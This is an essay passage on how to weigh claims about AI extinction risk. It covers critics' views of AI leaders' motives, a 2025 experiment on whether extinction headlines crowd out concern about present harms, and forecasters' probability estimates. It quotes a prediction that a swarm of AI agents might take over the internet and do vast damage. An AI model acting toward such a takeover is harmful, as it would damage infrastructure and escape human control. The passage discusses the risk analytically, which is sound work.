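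In *Some of All Fears*, the technology commentator Sharp (2026) also accepts that AI leaders are sincere, but thinks they are trapped in an echo chamber. He points out that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI considered GPT-2, which is very weak by today's standards, too dangerous to release. He calls their present fears vague and unfalsifiable, but one of the warnings he quotes is specific and testable. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By the autumn of 2027 people will have a much better idea whether that was reasonable.

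Sharp is more persuasive about the obstacles an AI would face than about the characters of the people who fear it. Sharp points out, for instance, that launching a nuclear missile requires several humans to cooperate and that large banks keep backup records on offline computers. Readers can check claims like these without judging whether people in San Francisco are "jittery".

People can also profit from playing the danger down. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares the AI industry with tobacco companies that assured the public that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies that denied the link between fossil fuels and climate change. People whose salaries, shares and reputations depend on AI have reason to resist the idea that it needs strict regulation. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and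 claimed that many executives express fear in private but soften their words in public "to sound sensible".

Yampolskiy's comparison is unfair in one respect. He describes sceptics as denying a scientific consensus, but the consensus he has in mind is largely that of AI safety researchers, who chose the field partly because they were worried. The evidence that smoking causes cancer came from decades of data on people who smoked, and no comparable data exist for superintelligence.

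Commercial motives can therefore encourage people to exaggerate the risk or to downplay it, sometimes in the same company. A firm may want investors to think its AI is immensely powerful, regulators to think it is under control, and recruits to think the work is important. A motive in either direction is a reason to give a speaker's claims less weight. In Todd's scoring, however, company leaders were fairly good forecasters of progress despite an obvious interest in exaggerating it.

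### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Critics of the extinction debate often say it distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers' rights. This is a claim about attention, so researchers can test it.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed some people headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

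This counts against the idea that an ordinary person has a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It is weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited space, time and money. A newspaper has one front page, a parliamentary committee has a limited number of sessions, and a donor who gives a million dollars to prevent extinction can't give the same money to a privacy campaign. To find out whether attention to extinction crowds out other subjects in institutions, researchers would have to count articles, hearings and grants.

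### How large the risk is

The estimates in these studies run from 0.12% among sceptical forecasters to around 50% in the Harvard audience. They concern slightly different outcomes over different periods, but that explains only a small part of the spread. Averaging them wouldn't help much, because the result would depend on how many people from each group took part. Averaging would also leave in place any error they all share.

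A forecaster's good record on other questions is only limited evidence that they can estimate probabilities this small. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.4% to each of a hundred unrelated events, and another gives 3%. We should expect about 0.4 of the events to happen if the first is right and about 3 if the second is right, so even a hundred outcomes might not show us which forecaster is more accurate. Extinction forecasts are harder still to check, because they concern a single event and nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

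The experiments on bias don't supply a correction either. The conjunction fallacy suggests lowering an estimate that came from a vivid story, and the research on floods suggests raising one that came from a lack of bad experiences. Neither gives the size of the adjustment, and one person may be making both errors at once.

These data do count against the claim that nobody sensible takes the danger seriously. The 2022 superforecasters were among the most sceptical groups surveyed, and they had no careers in AI safety to protect. They put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 0.38%. If that is correct, the expected number of deaths, out of eight billion people, is about 30 million, or roughly half the number killed in the Second World War.
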